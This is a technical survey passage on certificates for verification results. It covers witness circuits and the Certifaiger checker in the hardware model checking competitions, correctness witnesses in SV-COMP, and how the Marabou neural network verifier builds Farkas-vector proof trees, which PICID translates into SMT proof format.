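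k-induction with k = 2 proves "a is 0" for the swapping circuit. If a is 0 in two consecutive states, b is also 0 in the second, because it holds the first state's a. The next swap moves this 0 into a. The property also holds in the circuit's first two states, which completes the proof without a separate invariant that b is always 0.

*Progress in Certifying Hardware Model Checking Results* (Yu, Biere and Heljanko, 2021) gives the example of a three-bit counter that counts from 0 to 4 and starts again. The property is that the counter never reaches 6. This property is not inductive, because 5 satisfies it and leads to 6. But no value leads to 5, so 6 never follows two consecutive states that satisfy the property, and 2-induction succeeds. Earlier certificates for k-induction either contained no inductive invariant or could be exponentially large.

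Preprocessing causes a different difficulty, because model checkers simplify a circuit before they analyse it, and the invariant they find describes the simplified circuit. *Certifying Phase Abstraction* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2024) addresses one of the most common simplifications, phase abstraction, which uses signals that repeat at fixed intervals, such as a clock, to merge several steps of the circuit into one. An invariant of the simplified circuit has no direct meaning for the states between the merged steps, so the designer can't simply test it on the original circuit.

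### A circuit as a certificate

The Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC) uses a certificate format that covers both cases. The model checker outputs a second circuit, the witness circuit, which simulates the original and has an inductive property.

For the 2-induction proof above, the witness keeps a and b and adds three bits. Two store the previous values of a and b, and the third, r, records whether a previous state exists yet. It is 0 at the start and 1 from the first step on. The witness's property is that a is 0 and that one of these conditions holds:

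- r is 0, and a and b have their starting values.
- r is 1, the stored value of a is 0, and swapping the stored values gives the current ones.

In both cases b is 0, so a is still 0 after the next swap, and the property is inductive. The model checker can build this witness mechanically from k. The witness's size grows in proportion to k and to the size of the circuit.

The general definition needs some notation. For the original circuit, L is its set of latches (one-bit memory elements), R describes their starting values, F describes a step, and P is the property to prove. C is a constraint that limits which states count, for example because the designer assumes that two inputs are never 1 together. The witness has its own L′, R′, F′, P′ and C′. K is the set of latches that both circuits share, and the numbers 0 and 1 mark the states before and after a step. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues,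 in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, require five implications:

| Check | Implication | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | R{K} and C ⇒ R′{K} and C′ | the witness can start wherever the original can |
| Transition | F<sub>0,1</sub>{K} and C<sub>0</sub> and C<sub>1</sub> and C′<sub>0</sub> ⇒ F′<sub>0,1</sub>{K} and C′<sub>1</sub> | the witness can follow every step of the original |
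| Property | C and C′ ⇒ (P′ ⇒ P) | a state that is good in the witness is good in the original |
| Base | R′{L′} and C′ ⇒ P′ | P′ holds at the start |
| Step | P′<sub>0</sub> and F′<sub>0,1</sub>{L′} and C′<sub>0</sub> and C′<sub>1</sub> ⇒ P′<sub>1</sub> | every step preserves P′ |

Certifaiger, the competition's checker for these certificates, turns each implication into a SAT formula that is satisfiable exactly when the implication can fail. The witness passes if all five formulas are unsatisfiable.

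A quick test also checks that R′ is stratified, meaning that the starting values of the latches do not depend on one another in a circle. Without this test, a model checker could "prove" any circuit safe by copying the original circuit, adding a latch x whose starting value is "not x", and setting P′ to "false". No value of x satisfies this definition, so the witness has no starting state and the base check passes trivially. The other four checks also pass.

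If a witness passes every check, the original circuit is safe. For any run of the original circuit, the witness has a run with the same values in the shared latches. The reset check and stratification ensure that it can start with those values and suitable values in its other latches. The transition check ensures that it can match each later step, because its other latches always have a next value. The base and step checks show that P′ holds throughout every run of the witness. By the property check, P then holds in the matching states of the original run, so the original circuit never reaches a bad state.

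A plain inductive invariant also fits the format. The witness is then a copy of the original circuit with the invariant as its property. A witness can omit any part of the circuit the proof doesn't need. For example, if the two swapping bits belonged to a large chip whose other parts did not affect them, a witness with only these two bits would be enough.

### From deductive proofs to Certifaiger

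Kedar Namjoshi proposed certifying model checkers in 2001. His certificates were deductive proofs, in which each step follows a rule of logic, and they covered properties written in the µ-calculus, a very expressive logic. In *Certifying Proofs for SAT-Based Model Checking* (2021), Griggio, Roveri and Tonetta developed deductive proofs that also cover several kinds of preprocessing, and found that producing them added negligible running time to the model checker. Other researchers verified a model checker itself, which removes the need for certificates but has the same drawbacks as verified solvers.

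Yu and her colleagues introduced Certifaiger and witness circuits for k-induction in 2021. Their first reset check tested whether, for every starting state of the original circuit, suitable starting values exist for the witness's additional latches. This check needs a QBF solver because combining "for every" with "there exists" goes beyond SAT. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (Yu, Froleyks and colleagues, 2022) requires that starting values not depend on one another in a cycle. This guarantees that suitable values exist, so SAT checks are enough.

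A year later, Yu, Froleyks and colleagues (2023) combined the proofs for a preprocessing step and the main algorithm into one witness circuit. They noted that still no viable industrial-strength model checker produced certificates. The 2024 work on phase abstraction dropped the requirement that the witness contain the whole original circuit, and the competition's version added constraints.

### The 2024 competition

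The Hardware Model Checking Competition has taken place since 2007, with several gaps. When it returned in 2024 after a four-year break, the organisers followed the SAT Competition's example and made certificates compulsory in the track for bit-level circuits, which consist of single-bit signals and logic gates. Model checkers had to supply a run that a simulator could replay if a property failed, or a witness circuit if it held.

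Participation rose despite the rule. Froleyks and colleagues count a record nine participants, up from three in the previous edition. This overstates the growth, because three of the nine were versions of one tool, ncip, and a fourth, voiraig, was a reference program by one of the organisers. Still, participants said that writing a correct model checker took far more effort than adding certificates.

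The 319 problems included safety properties of open-source RISC-V processors, comparisons of circuits and translated C programs. Each tool had an hour per problem, and the checker had ten. The table combines the figures from Froleyks and colleagues with the results that HWMCC (2024) published:

| Tool | Certificates | Valid | Time added by checking | Size of witness relative to circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
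| ric3 | 248 | 248 | 34% | 1.48 |
| pavy | 217 | 217 | 66% | 1.22 |
| supercar | 197 | 177 | 15% | 2.62 |
| fric3 | 181 | 174 | 26% | 1.85 |
| ncip-portfolio | 157 | 149 | 23% | 2.00 |
| mc-zhulf | 152 | 152 | 2% | 1.66 |
| ncip-minicraig | 149 | 140 | 5% | 1.96 |
| ncip-cadicraig | 148 | 148 | 17% | 2.13 |
| voiraig | 87 | 87 | 2% | 1.46 |

Checking every answer from the winner, ric3, added 34% to its running time on the problems it solved. Checking witness circuits took nearly all of this extra time, since replaying counterexamples is quick. Across all tools, a witness had on average 1.74 times as many gates as the original circuit, and more than 80% of witnesses were less than twice as large as the original.

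Witness size was a poor predictor of checking time. One witness from supercar had over 7 million gates for a circuit with fewer than 2,000, but Certifaiger checked it within 15 minutes, less time than supercar took to solve the problem. On six problems, solving and checking together took clearly more than an hour. For five of them, another tool produced a witness that Certifaiger could check in under 100 seconds, so the delay probably came from how the slower witnesses were built rather than from the problems.

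Of the 1,536 certificates, 44 were invalid. Of these, 23 were counterexamples and 21 were witness circuits, about 2% of the 1,083 witness circuits submitted. At least some of the answers that came with the invalid certificates were also wrong, because eight of supercar's invalid counterexamples were for properties that other tools had proved.

The number would have been much higher if the organisers had not fuzzed the tools before the competition. At first, every entrant produced invalid certificates. The organisers reduced the failing circuits to minimal examples and sent them to the developers, and most tools then passed thousands of generated tests.

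### A checker that needs a strong SAT solver

Checking a witness circuit takes more work than checking a SAT proof with hints. Certifaiger has to solve five SAT formulas, and for the 2024 competition it used Kissat, one of the fastest SAT solvers. Froleyks, Yu and Biere note in *Challenging Certificates from Model Checking* that the transition and step checks are usually the only difficult ones, because they contain the logic of the circuit's steps.

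The researchers submitted 20 such checks, all from ric3's certificates, to the SAT Competition as test problems. The older solver MiniSat failed to finish 11 of them within ten hours. In one case, ric3 had solved the original model-checking problem in 0.64 seconds. They chose these checks for their difficulty, and Kissat handled every valid certificate from the competition within the time limit. But MiniSat's failures mean a small, simple program could not replace Kissat in this role.

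Kissat's "unsatisfiable" answers must therefore be trusted unless Kissat also writes a SAT proof for each one and a verified checker accepts the proof. Even then, the program that builds the five formulas would be unverified. Froleyks and colleagues name a fully verified certificate checker as a future goal.

### Is certification free?

The model checker abc, which had dominated the bit-level track since 2008, could not compete in 2024 because it produces no certificates. Froleyks and colleagues therefore ran the version of abc that had won in 2020 against ric3, using the computers from the 2020 competition:

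| Problems solved within an hour | 324 problems from 2020 | 319 problems from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ric3 | 297 | 243 |
| ric3, including time for certificates and checking | 296 | 242 |
| abc | 261 | 227 |

Even when the one-hour limit included certificate checking, ric3 solved 35 more of the 2020 problems and 15 more of the 2024 problems than abc. The organisers concluded that certification need not make model checking less efficient.

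The comparison with abc is weak evidence for this. The two programs differ in their algorithms and engineering, and ric3's developers had four more years of research to draw on. If certificates had slowed ric3 by a fifth, it might still have won. The first two rows of the table are more informative because they compare ric3 with and without certificates. It solved one fewer problem in each set when it produced them.

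In 2024, ric3 solved 248 of the 319 problems in the certified bit-level track and 249 in the word-level track, where tools did not need to supply certificates. The organisers had translated the bit-level problems from the word-level ones, in which circuits operate on whole numbers. The input formats differ, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but if producing certificates had hindered ric3 much, it would probably have solved noticeably fewer problems in the certified track.

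Neither comparison measures how ric3 would perform with the techniques its developers left out because they had no certificates for them. The comparisons also don't show that certificates would be easy to add to an established tool. The developers of abc would have to write certificates for many simplifications that they designed without certification in mind. Certification appears to add little overhead in a model checker built to support it, but a fair test of its full effect on performance would require a version of abc with certificates, or a version of ric3 free to use any technique.

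### Liveness and word-level circuits

In 2025, the organisers extended the requirements, but mainly for counterexamples. According to Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, the rules and the winners' results were as follows:

| Track | Counterexample | Proof that the property holds | Winner | Properties it reported to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-level safety | required | required | ric3 | 175 |
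| Word-level, without arrays | required (new) | not required | ric3 | 170 |
| Word-level, with arrays | required (new) | not required | pono | 110 |
| Bit-level liveness (new) | required | optional | nuXmv | 113 |

In the bit-level safety track, only 9 of 992 witness circuits (about 1%) were invalid. ric3 won again, and Certifaiger accepted all of its certificates. The organisers also ran abc outside the ranking, and it solved 255 problems to ric3's 274. They describe this abc as the 2020 version, but it came from a software package released in 2025, so the comparison is no better a test of how much producing certificates reduces a solver's performance.

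A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for example that a processor answers every request. A counterexample is a run that enters a loop in which the event never occurs. A proof that the property holds is harder to certify, because an inductive invariant describes single states and does not by itself show that the system makes progress.

One solution is to add memory to the circuit so that it can store an earlier state and detect when it returns to that state. The liveness property then becomes a safety property, "the circuit never completes a loop without the event", which a model checker can certify with an invariant. Researchers had used this method for certificates by 2013, but many liveness algorithms work differently. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025) say in their competition report that liveness proofs may become compulsory in future editions. Requiring them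 would have had little effect in 2025, when nuXmv was the only competing entrant.

The organisers plan to require safety proofs for word-level circuits too, and a checker named Cerbotor already exists. However, the checks would use an SMT solver instead of a SAT solver, so they would depend on the proofs that SMT developers have struggled to standardise. Froleyks and colleagues add that some word-level techniques still lack a way to generate certificates.

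The 2025 competition appears to be the latest. Reports on the 2024 and 2025 competitions appeared in the proceedings of the conference that hosted them. *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, the September 2026 volume edited by Dutertre and Könighofer (2026), lists no competition report, but it does include new research on certificates for model checking, such as a paper on certifying a simplification that merges equivalent signals.

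### Witnesses for software

The hardware competition began with a disagreement in 2006 over its input language. Daniel Kröning and Armin Biere wanted circuits because their meaning is simple and clear. Dirk Beyer wanted programs in C, and in 2012 he held the first Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). Its verifiers must also produce certificates for many of their answers, but these leave much more work to the checker than the hardware competition's certificates do.

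An SV-COMP verifier that finds a program correct outputs a correctness witness, which typically lists invariants such as "i is at most n whenever the loop begins". A separate tool, the validator, uses these to try to confirm the result. The invariants need not be inductive. If the swapping circuit were a C program, a witness could contain only the invariant that a is 0, and the validator would have to discover that b is also 0. In the worst case, the validator has to prove the program correct again.

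A newer version of the format lets a verifier mark invariants as inductive, but this feature came too late for the 2026 competition, according to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026). Instead, the organisers cut the validators' processor time for a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5, while verifiers still had 15 minutes per problem. The organisers hoped this would encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem.

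In total, the verifiers used nine years of processor time in the final runs and the validators eight, so the competition's approach takes a lot of computation. These totals don't measure how long checking one witness takes compared with solving one problem, because several validators may examine the same witness. In the 2025 hardware competition, by contrast, checking all bit-level answers took 33 hours of running time, after 900 hours of solving that included time spent on problems no tool solved.

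Many correct answers remain unconfirmed. In the category for showing that a program never reaches an error location, the verifier ESBMC-kind earned points for 7,273 answers, while another 2,456 agreed with the expected result but no validator confirmed the required witness. UAutomizer, which won the overall ranking, had 16,550 successful answers and 736 unconfirmed ones.

UAutomizer also ranked first overall among validators of correctness witnesses, and the second and third, CPAchecker and Goblint, compete as verifiers too. Such validators are hardly simpler than the verifiers whose witnesses they check. If UAutomizer validates its own witness, a bug in its model of C could affect both the proof and the check.

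Validators also make mistakes. The competition recorded 11 cases in which UAutomizer confirmed an incorrect correctness witness, out of about 74,000 witnesses it handled. MetaVal, the winner in the error-location category, had 17. These numbers are approximate because the organisers often don't know whether a witness is correct. In those cases, they adopt the validators' majority verdict if at least two validators reached a verdict and at least 75% of those agree.

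Large parts of the competition require no correctness witnesses. In 2026, the format or the validators could not yet handle them for memory safety, for data races, or in the error-location categories for arrays, floating-point numbers and programs that build data structures in memory. Witnesses for termination and for most properties of concurrent programs did not affect the score. In these categories, an answer of "correct" counts if it matches the organisers' expected result, a check that is possible only when the right answer is already known.

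Part of the difference comes from how precisely the input's meaning is defined. The hardware format has latches and logic gates, and everyone agrees on what they do. Beyer and Strejček describe a clear formal semantics as "painfully missing" for C and Java. In 2026 they tried out SV-LIB, a new language with a precise meaning for writing verification problems, but no validator for its correctness witnesses was ready.

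*Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) presents CPV, a tool that translates C programs into circuits and runs hardware model checkers on them. CPV turns a counterexample for the circuit back into a witness for the program, but the paper leaves the translation of correctness witnesses to future work. A witness circuit could already certify that the translated circuit is safe, but the user would still have to trust the translation from C, where the language's unclear semantics cause problems.

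## How a neural network verifier proves that no counterexample exists

A neural network computes its output in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = x if x is positive, and 0 otherwise

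In the first case the neuron is active, and in the second it is inactive.

A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. Linear inequalities usually describe the region and the set. The query is satisfiable if some input in the region produces a forbidden output, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

A network with one input, one ReLU neuron and one output is enough to show how a proof works:

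y = 2·ReLU(x) − x

The query is whether y can be 1.5 or more when x lies between −1 and 1. It can't, because y equals x when x is positive and −x when x is negative, so y never exceeds 1 in this range. The verifier has to reach the same conclusion by a method that also works for networks with hundreds of neurons.

### Linear constraints and case splits

The Marabou verifier separates the query into linear constraints and ReLU constraints. A linear programming solver can efficiently find values that satisfy all the linear equations and inequalities, or establish that there are none.

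In the example, let f stand for ReLU(x) and a for the difference f − x, which is 0 when the neuron is active. The linear part of the query consists of two equations and a range for each variable:

- E1: 2f − x − y = 0
- E2: f − x − a = 0
- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0 ≤ f ≤ 1, 0 ≤ a ≤ 2, 1.5 ≤ y ≤ 3

The lower bound on y describes the forbidden outputs. The upper bounds on f, a and y follow from the range of x.

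These constraints have a solution: x = 0.5, f = 1, a = 0.5 and y = 1.5. It is not a counterexample, because ReLU(0.5) is 0.5 and not 1. The linear constraints alone therefore can't settle the query, and the verifier splits it into two cases:

- The neuron is active: x ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, so f = x.
- The neuron is inactive: x ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0, so f = 0.

Every input belongs to at least one case, and within each case the ReLU constraint is linear. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) explains that the extra variable a is there so that a split only changes bounds and adds no new equations.

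Here neither case has a solution, so the query is unsatisfiable. In a larger network, the linear solver may find values that violate another ReLU constraint, so the verifier splits on that neuron too. It stops when it finds a counterexample, meaning values that satisfy every constraint, or when no case has a solution.

A network with n ReLU neurons can require up to 2<sup>n</sup> cases. Verifiers therefore try to tighten the variables' bounds before splitting into cases. For instance, if a neuron's input can't be negative, the neuron is always active and needs no split. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes this alternation of tightening and splitting, called branch and bound, as a key technique of many verifiers.

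### Farkas' lemma

The proof has to show that each case has no solution. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that this is always possible with a list of multipliers. For a matrix A and a vector b, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some vector x with no negative entries satisfies Ax = b.
- Some vector w satisfies wᵀA ≥ 0 in every entry and wᵀb < 0.

Both can't be true. Multiplying Ax = b by wᵀ gives wᵀAx = wᵀb. The left side is at least 0, because neither wᵀA nor x has negative entries, but the right side is negative.

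In a verification query, each variable has a lower and an upper bound. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, adapted the lemma to this form. Let V be the list of variables v<sub>1</sub>, …, v<sub>n</sub>, with lower bounds l<sub>i</sub> and upper bounds u<sub>i</sub>. The constraints AV = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u have no solution exactly if there is a vector w for which

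wᵀAV = c<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>

has a negative maximum within the bounds:

(sum of c<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub> over all positive c<sub>i</sub>) + (sum of c<sub>i</sub>l<sub>i</sub> over all negative c<sub>i</sub>) < 0

The vector w, called a Farkas vector, contains one multiplier for each equation. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives a single equation with 0 on the right. Its left side is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. If this maximum is below 0, the equation can't hold.

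In the example, these multipliers refute the two cases:

| Case | Multipliers for E1 and E2 | Combined equation | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | 1 and −2 | x − y + 2a = 0 | 1 − 1.5 + 0 = −0.5 |
| inactive | 1 and 0 | 2f − x − y = 0 | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

With the bounds from before the split, the same combinations have maximums of 3.5 and 1.5, so they don't prove infeasibility. No other multipliers would prove it either, because the linear constraints have a solution under those bounds.

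As with the odd loops in graph colouring, the user only has to understand the easy half of the lemma, that a suitable vector rules out a solution. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) shows that if a system of linear inequalities in d variables has no solution, this can be proved by combining at most d + 1 of the inequalities.

### How the verifier finds the multipliers

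Marabou solves the linear constraints with the Simplex algorithm, which repeatedly rewrites the equations by adding multiples of one to another. Each resulting equation is therefore a linear combination of the original ones, and the verifier can record the multipliers.

In the active case, for example, Simplex may use E2 to replace f by x + a in E1. This gives y = x + 2a, which is E1 minus twice E2. Since x is at most 1 and a is at most 0, y is at most 1, which contradicts its lower bound of 1.5. The proof of this contradiction consists of the multipliers 1 for E1 and −2 for E2.

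Isac and colleagues show that whenever Simplex finds no solution, it has found a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. But verifiers also tighten bounds throughout the search, and may derive the final contradiction from a long chain of earlier tightenings. A search can involve many thousands of tightenings, and most may not contribute to any contradiction, so storing a separate proof for each would waste memory.

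Their solution is to store two vectors for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector shows how to derive the bound directly from the ground bounds, meaning those given by the query and the splits so far. All the vectors start at zero. When the verifier uses an equation v = c<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>k</sub>v<sub>k</sub> to tighten the upper bound of v, it computes the new vector for that bound as the sum of three parts:

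- c<sub>i</sub> times the upper-bound vector of v<sub>i</sub>, for each positive c<sub>i</sub>
- c<sub>i</sub> times the lower-bound vector of v<sub>i</sub>, for each negative c<sub>i</sub>
- the multipliers that produce the equation c<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>k</sub>v<sub>k</sub> − v = 0 from the original ones

For a lower bound, the words "upper" and "lower" change places.

Suppose that in the active case the verifier tightens bounds with E1 and E2 as they stand, without combining them first:

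| New bound | Equation | Bounds used | Vector for the new bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| f ≥ 0.75 | f = x/2 + y/2 | x ≥ 0, y ≥ 1.5 | (−1/2, 0) |
| x ≥ 0.75 | x = f − a | f ≥ 0.75, a ≤ 0 | (−1/2, 1) |
| f ≥ 1.125 | f = x/2 + y/2 | x ≥ 0.75, y ≥ 1.5 | (−3/4, 1/2) |

The last bound contradicts f ≤ 1. That upper bound was there from the start, so its vector is still (0, 0). Subtracting the lower bound's vector from it gives (3/4, −1/2), and the combined equation is

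f − x/4 − 3y/4 + a/2 = 0

With the ground bounds x ≥ 0, f ≤ 1, y ≥ 1.5 and a ≤ 0, the left side is at most 1 − 0 − 1.125 + 0 = −0.125. This proof is valid but differs from the one with multipliers 1 and −2. It omits the intermediate bound x ≥ 0.75, and it would still contain only two numbers if the verifier had tightened bounds a thousand times. For n variables and m equations, the stored vectors contain 2nm numbers, however many bounds the verifier derives.

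### The proof tree and its checker

The full proof has the same shape as the search. Its root is the query, each split adds two branches, and each leaf has a Farkas vector:

```
query: E1, E2, original bounds, f = ReLU(x)
|-- active   (x >= 0, a <= 0):  multipliers 1, -2
|-- inactive (x <= 0, f <= 0):  multipliers 1, 0
```

The bounds introduced by a split become ground bounds for its branch, and the verifier resets their vectors to zero. It can keep all the other vectors because a split only tightens the ground bounds, so each old combination still proves a bound at least as tight as before. If a split directly contradicts a known bound, for example by setting a neuron's output to 0 when it must be at least 0.25, the leaf contains only the name of the variable whose bound is contradicted.

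A checker for the example would proceed as follows:

1. It confirms that the root has the same equations, bounds and ReLU constraint as the query.
2. It confirms that the two branches are the active and inactive cases of a ReLU constraint in the query. Without this check, a faulty verifier could leave out the case that contains a counterexample.
3. It enters the active branch, updates the bounds of x and a, combines the equations with the multipliers 1 and −2, and finds a maximum of −0.5.
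4. It returns to the original bounds, enters the inactive branch and does the same with the multipliers 1 and 0.
5. Both maximums are negative, so it accepts the proof.

In a larger tree, the checker repeats these steps at every split and leaf. It only multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and avoiding division makes rounding errors less likely. It doesn't need to run Simplex or choose which neuron to split on.

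The tree can still be exponentially large. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, even for properties that only set bounds on inputs and outputs. If every unsatisfiable query had a short proof of any kind, NP would equal coNP.

### Lemmas that replace a split

A Farkas vector can't prove a bound that depends on the ReLU function. For example, if f = ReLU(x) and f is at most 5, then x is at most 5, but this doesn't follow from the linear equations alone. The proof records such a step as a bound-tightening lemma, which consists of the known bound, a Farkas vector that proves it, the new bound and the rule that connects them. The new bound counts as a ground bound at that point in the tree and in all the branches below it.

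The checker permits only a fixed list of rules. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists eight for Marabou, each of which derives one variable's bound from another's. Under one of these rules, if f has a positive lower bound, the neuron is active, so a ≤ 0.

This rule is enough to avoid the split in the example. By E1, f = x/2 + y/2. Since x is at least −1 and y is at least 1.5, f is at least 0.25, and the vector for this bound is (−1/2, 0). Because f is positive, the neuron must be active, so the lemma adds a ≤ 0 to the original bounds. The multipliers 1 and −2 now refute the whole query, because the refutation does not need x ≥ 0, the other bound from the active case. The proof tree shrinks to a root with one lemma and one Farkas vector.

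A sloping bound also removes the split:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 for every x from −1 to 1

On a graph, ReLU runs along the horizontal axis from x = −1 to 0 and then rises to the point (1, 1). The upper bound on f, (x + 1)/2, is the straight line between the two ends. Since f ≤ (x + 1)/2, 2f − x is at most 1. By E1, y = 2f − x, so y can't be 1.5.

To express this argument as a Farkas vector, the verifier can add a variable s with the equation E3: 2f − x − s = 0 and the bound s ≤ 1 from the lemma. Multiplying E1, E2 and E3 by 1, 0 and −1 and adding the results gives s − y = 0, but the left side is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

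The lemma needs its own justification, which must contain three things:

- the ReLU constraint it applies to
- proofs that the neuron's input is at least −1 and at most 1
- a rule that derives the sloping bound from these two limits

In the example, the limits are part of the query, but each limit on a neuron deeper in the network needs a Farkas vector. To prove that a variable is at most 1, the verifier uses the vector to show that assuming the variable is greater than 1 leads to a contradiction.

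The proof that ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 uses both limits on x, x ≥ −1 and x ≤ 1. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0, and (x + 1)/2 is at least 0 because x ≥ −1. Otherwise ReLU(x) is x, which is at most (x + 1)/2 because x ≤ 1. The bound would be false if x could be 2, since ReLU(2) is 2 but (2 + 1)/2 is only 1.5. A bug in the calculation of the limits could therefore lead to a false "verified" verdict, so the checker can't accept the bound without proofs of both limits.

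So the case distinction hasn't disappeared. It has moved into the proof of a general rule, which somebody has to prove only once. Gokavarapu proves the rule for any limits l < 0 < u:

ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

Together with ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) ≥ x, this inequality defines the smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u.

The sloping bound has no advantage over Marabou's simpler rule for a single neuron, but it does when the outputs of n copies of the example network, each with its own input, are added together. The total never exceeds n, and n sloping bounds and one Farkas vector are enough to prove that it can't reach n + 0.5. With only splits and Marabou's eight rules, the tree needs at least 2<sup>n−1</sup> leaves, because while two or more neurons remain undecided, the linear constraints still allow a total of n + 0.5 and no rule decides another neuron.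 For 20 copies, that is more than half a million leaves.

Marabou's eight rules don't include the sloping bound, but some faster verifiers depend on such bounds. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies verifiers by the evidence they construct. One type relaxes the network to linear constraints and finds multipliers that prove the property for the whole region at once. Another rules out every combination of active and inactive neurons that would violate the property. Marabou's proof trees contain this second kind of evidence.

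### The first experiment

When Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022, they knew of no other neural network verifier that could prove its "unsatisfiable" answers. They tested it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with four properties for each of 45 networks. Marabou found 113 of the 180 queries unsatisfiable.

| Result for the 113 unsatisfiable queries | |
|---|---|
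| Leaves in all proof trees | over 1.46 million |
| Leaves that the checker rejected | 77 |
| Queries with every leaf accepted | 97 |
| Average time added by producing proofs | 5.7% |

Only about one in 19,000 leaves was rejected, but these affected 16 of the 113 queries. A single rejected leaf makes a proof incomplete, because a counterexample could exist in the case that leaf covers. Most of the 16 queries had only a few rejected leaves, while one had many.

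The likely cause was rounding. Marabou uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and small errors can build up as Simplex rewrites the equations. A Farkas vector may then be slightly wrong even though the case has no solution. In the example, an error of 0.01 in a multiplier would not invalidate the proof, because the maximum is −0.5. If the maximum were −0.000001, a much smaller error could make the proof fail.

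Isac and colleagues passed each rejected leaf to the SMT solver cvc5, which uses exact arithmetic. It confirmed that all 77 had no solution, in under 20 seconds each. The researchers concluded that all of Marabou's answers in the experiment were correct, even where its proofs were incorrect. For the 16 repaired queries, this conclusion also depends on cvc5 being correct, unless cvc5 writes proofs for the leaves and a checker accepts them.

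This division of labour is promising because SMT solvers are far too slow to verify most networks alone. Marabou did nearly all the work and left cvc5 a few small problems. But the repair may not always be so easy. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reran the same 180 queries, and one still either failed the proof check or ran out of memory, depending on the method.

The paper describes checking as shorter than solving "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that checking took about a third of the solving time or about two thirds. Either would be acceptable for most uses.

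The full overhead of producing proofs is probably higher than 5.7%, because the researchers switched off the bound-tightening methods in Marabou that did not yet support proof production. Users who wanted proofs would also have had to do without these methods, much as early users of SMT proofs had to do without some simplifications. Marabou's preprocessing stayed on but produced no proofs, so each proof covered only the preprocessed query. The checker, like Marabou, used floating-point arithmetic, which left it open to rounding errors. Later work includes checkers with exact arithmetic and methods for making the proofs smaller.

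### The same proof in SAT and SMT terms

Most parts of a proof tree have a counterpart in SAT or SMT solving. Let the Boolean variable p mean "the neuron is active". The Farkas vector for the active case shows that p cannot be true, which gives the clause (not p). The vector for the inactive case gives the clause (p). Resolving the two gives the empty clause, as in the last step of the resolution proof for the four-clause formula.

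Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, turn this correspondence into a working verifier. The SAT solver CaDiCaL chooses which neurons are active, and Marabou serves as the theory solver that checks whether the linear constraints allow this choice. PICID writes the whole proof in Alethe, the SMT proof format, with these counterparts:

| Neural network proof | SAT or SMT counterpart |
|---|---|
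| counterexample | satisfying assignment |
| split on a neuron | decision on a Boolean variable |
| Farkas vector at a leaf | justification of a theory lemma about linear arithmetic |
| bound-tightening lemma | theory lemma combined with resolution steps |
| combining the cases into one verdict | clausal proof in LRAT, translated into resolution steps |
| leaf without a valid vector | hole, a step without a justification |

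Translating a Farkas vector into Alethe takes a small calculation, because Alethe requires a multiplier for every bound as well as every equation. In the active case, the multipliers are 1 for E1, −2 for E2, 1 for x ≤ 1, 1 for y ≥ 1.5 and 2 for a ≤ 0. The multipliers for the bounds are the absolute values of the coefficients in x − y + 2a. PICID computes them with exact arithmetic, although the rest of Marabou uses rounded arithmetic.

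The SAT solver also lets the verifier learn clauses from contradictions, which the 2022 proof trees did not support. Suppose the verifier reaches a leaf after assuming that neurons p, q and r are all active, but the Farkas vector and the lemmas behind it use only bounds that come from p and r. The contradiction then doesn't depend on q, so the verifier can learn the clause (not p or not r). This clause rules out the same combination everywhere else in the search, including in the branch where q is inactive, where a plain proof tree would have to refute it again.

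Two weaknesses of the 2022 proofs remain in PICID. It doesn't prove Marabou's preprocessing correct, a step that was long a problem for SMT solvers too. And because Marabou searches with floating-point numbers, it can produce an invalid Farkas vector. PICID tests each vector before writing it and records a hole if it fails, so the finished proof shows which cases it doesn't rule out.

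## The size, checking and adoption of neural network proofs

Certificates became routine in SAT solving because solvers could write them with little extra code, the files fit on a disk, and checking took about as much time as solving, or less. In neural network verification, these conditions hold only partly, and mostly for small networks. Most research on proofs has focused on Marabou, which works differently from the verifiers that win competitions.

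### Why the proofs are so large

The number of leaves in a proof tree can double with each level of splits, so 20 levels can produce more than a million leaves, each with its own Farkas vector. The lemmas used to avoid splits also have vectors. Marabou records lemmas as it derives them, before it is clear which ones a later contradiction will use.

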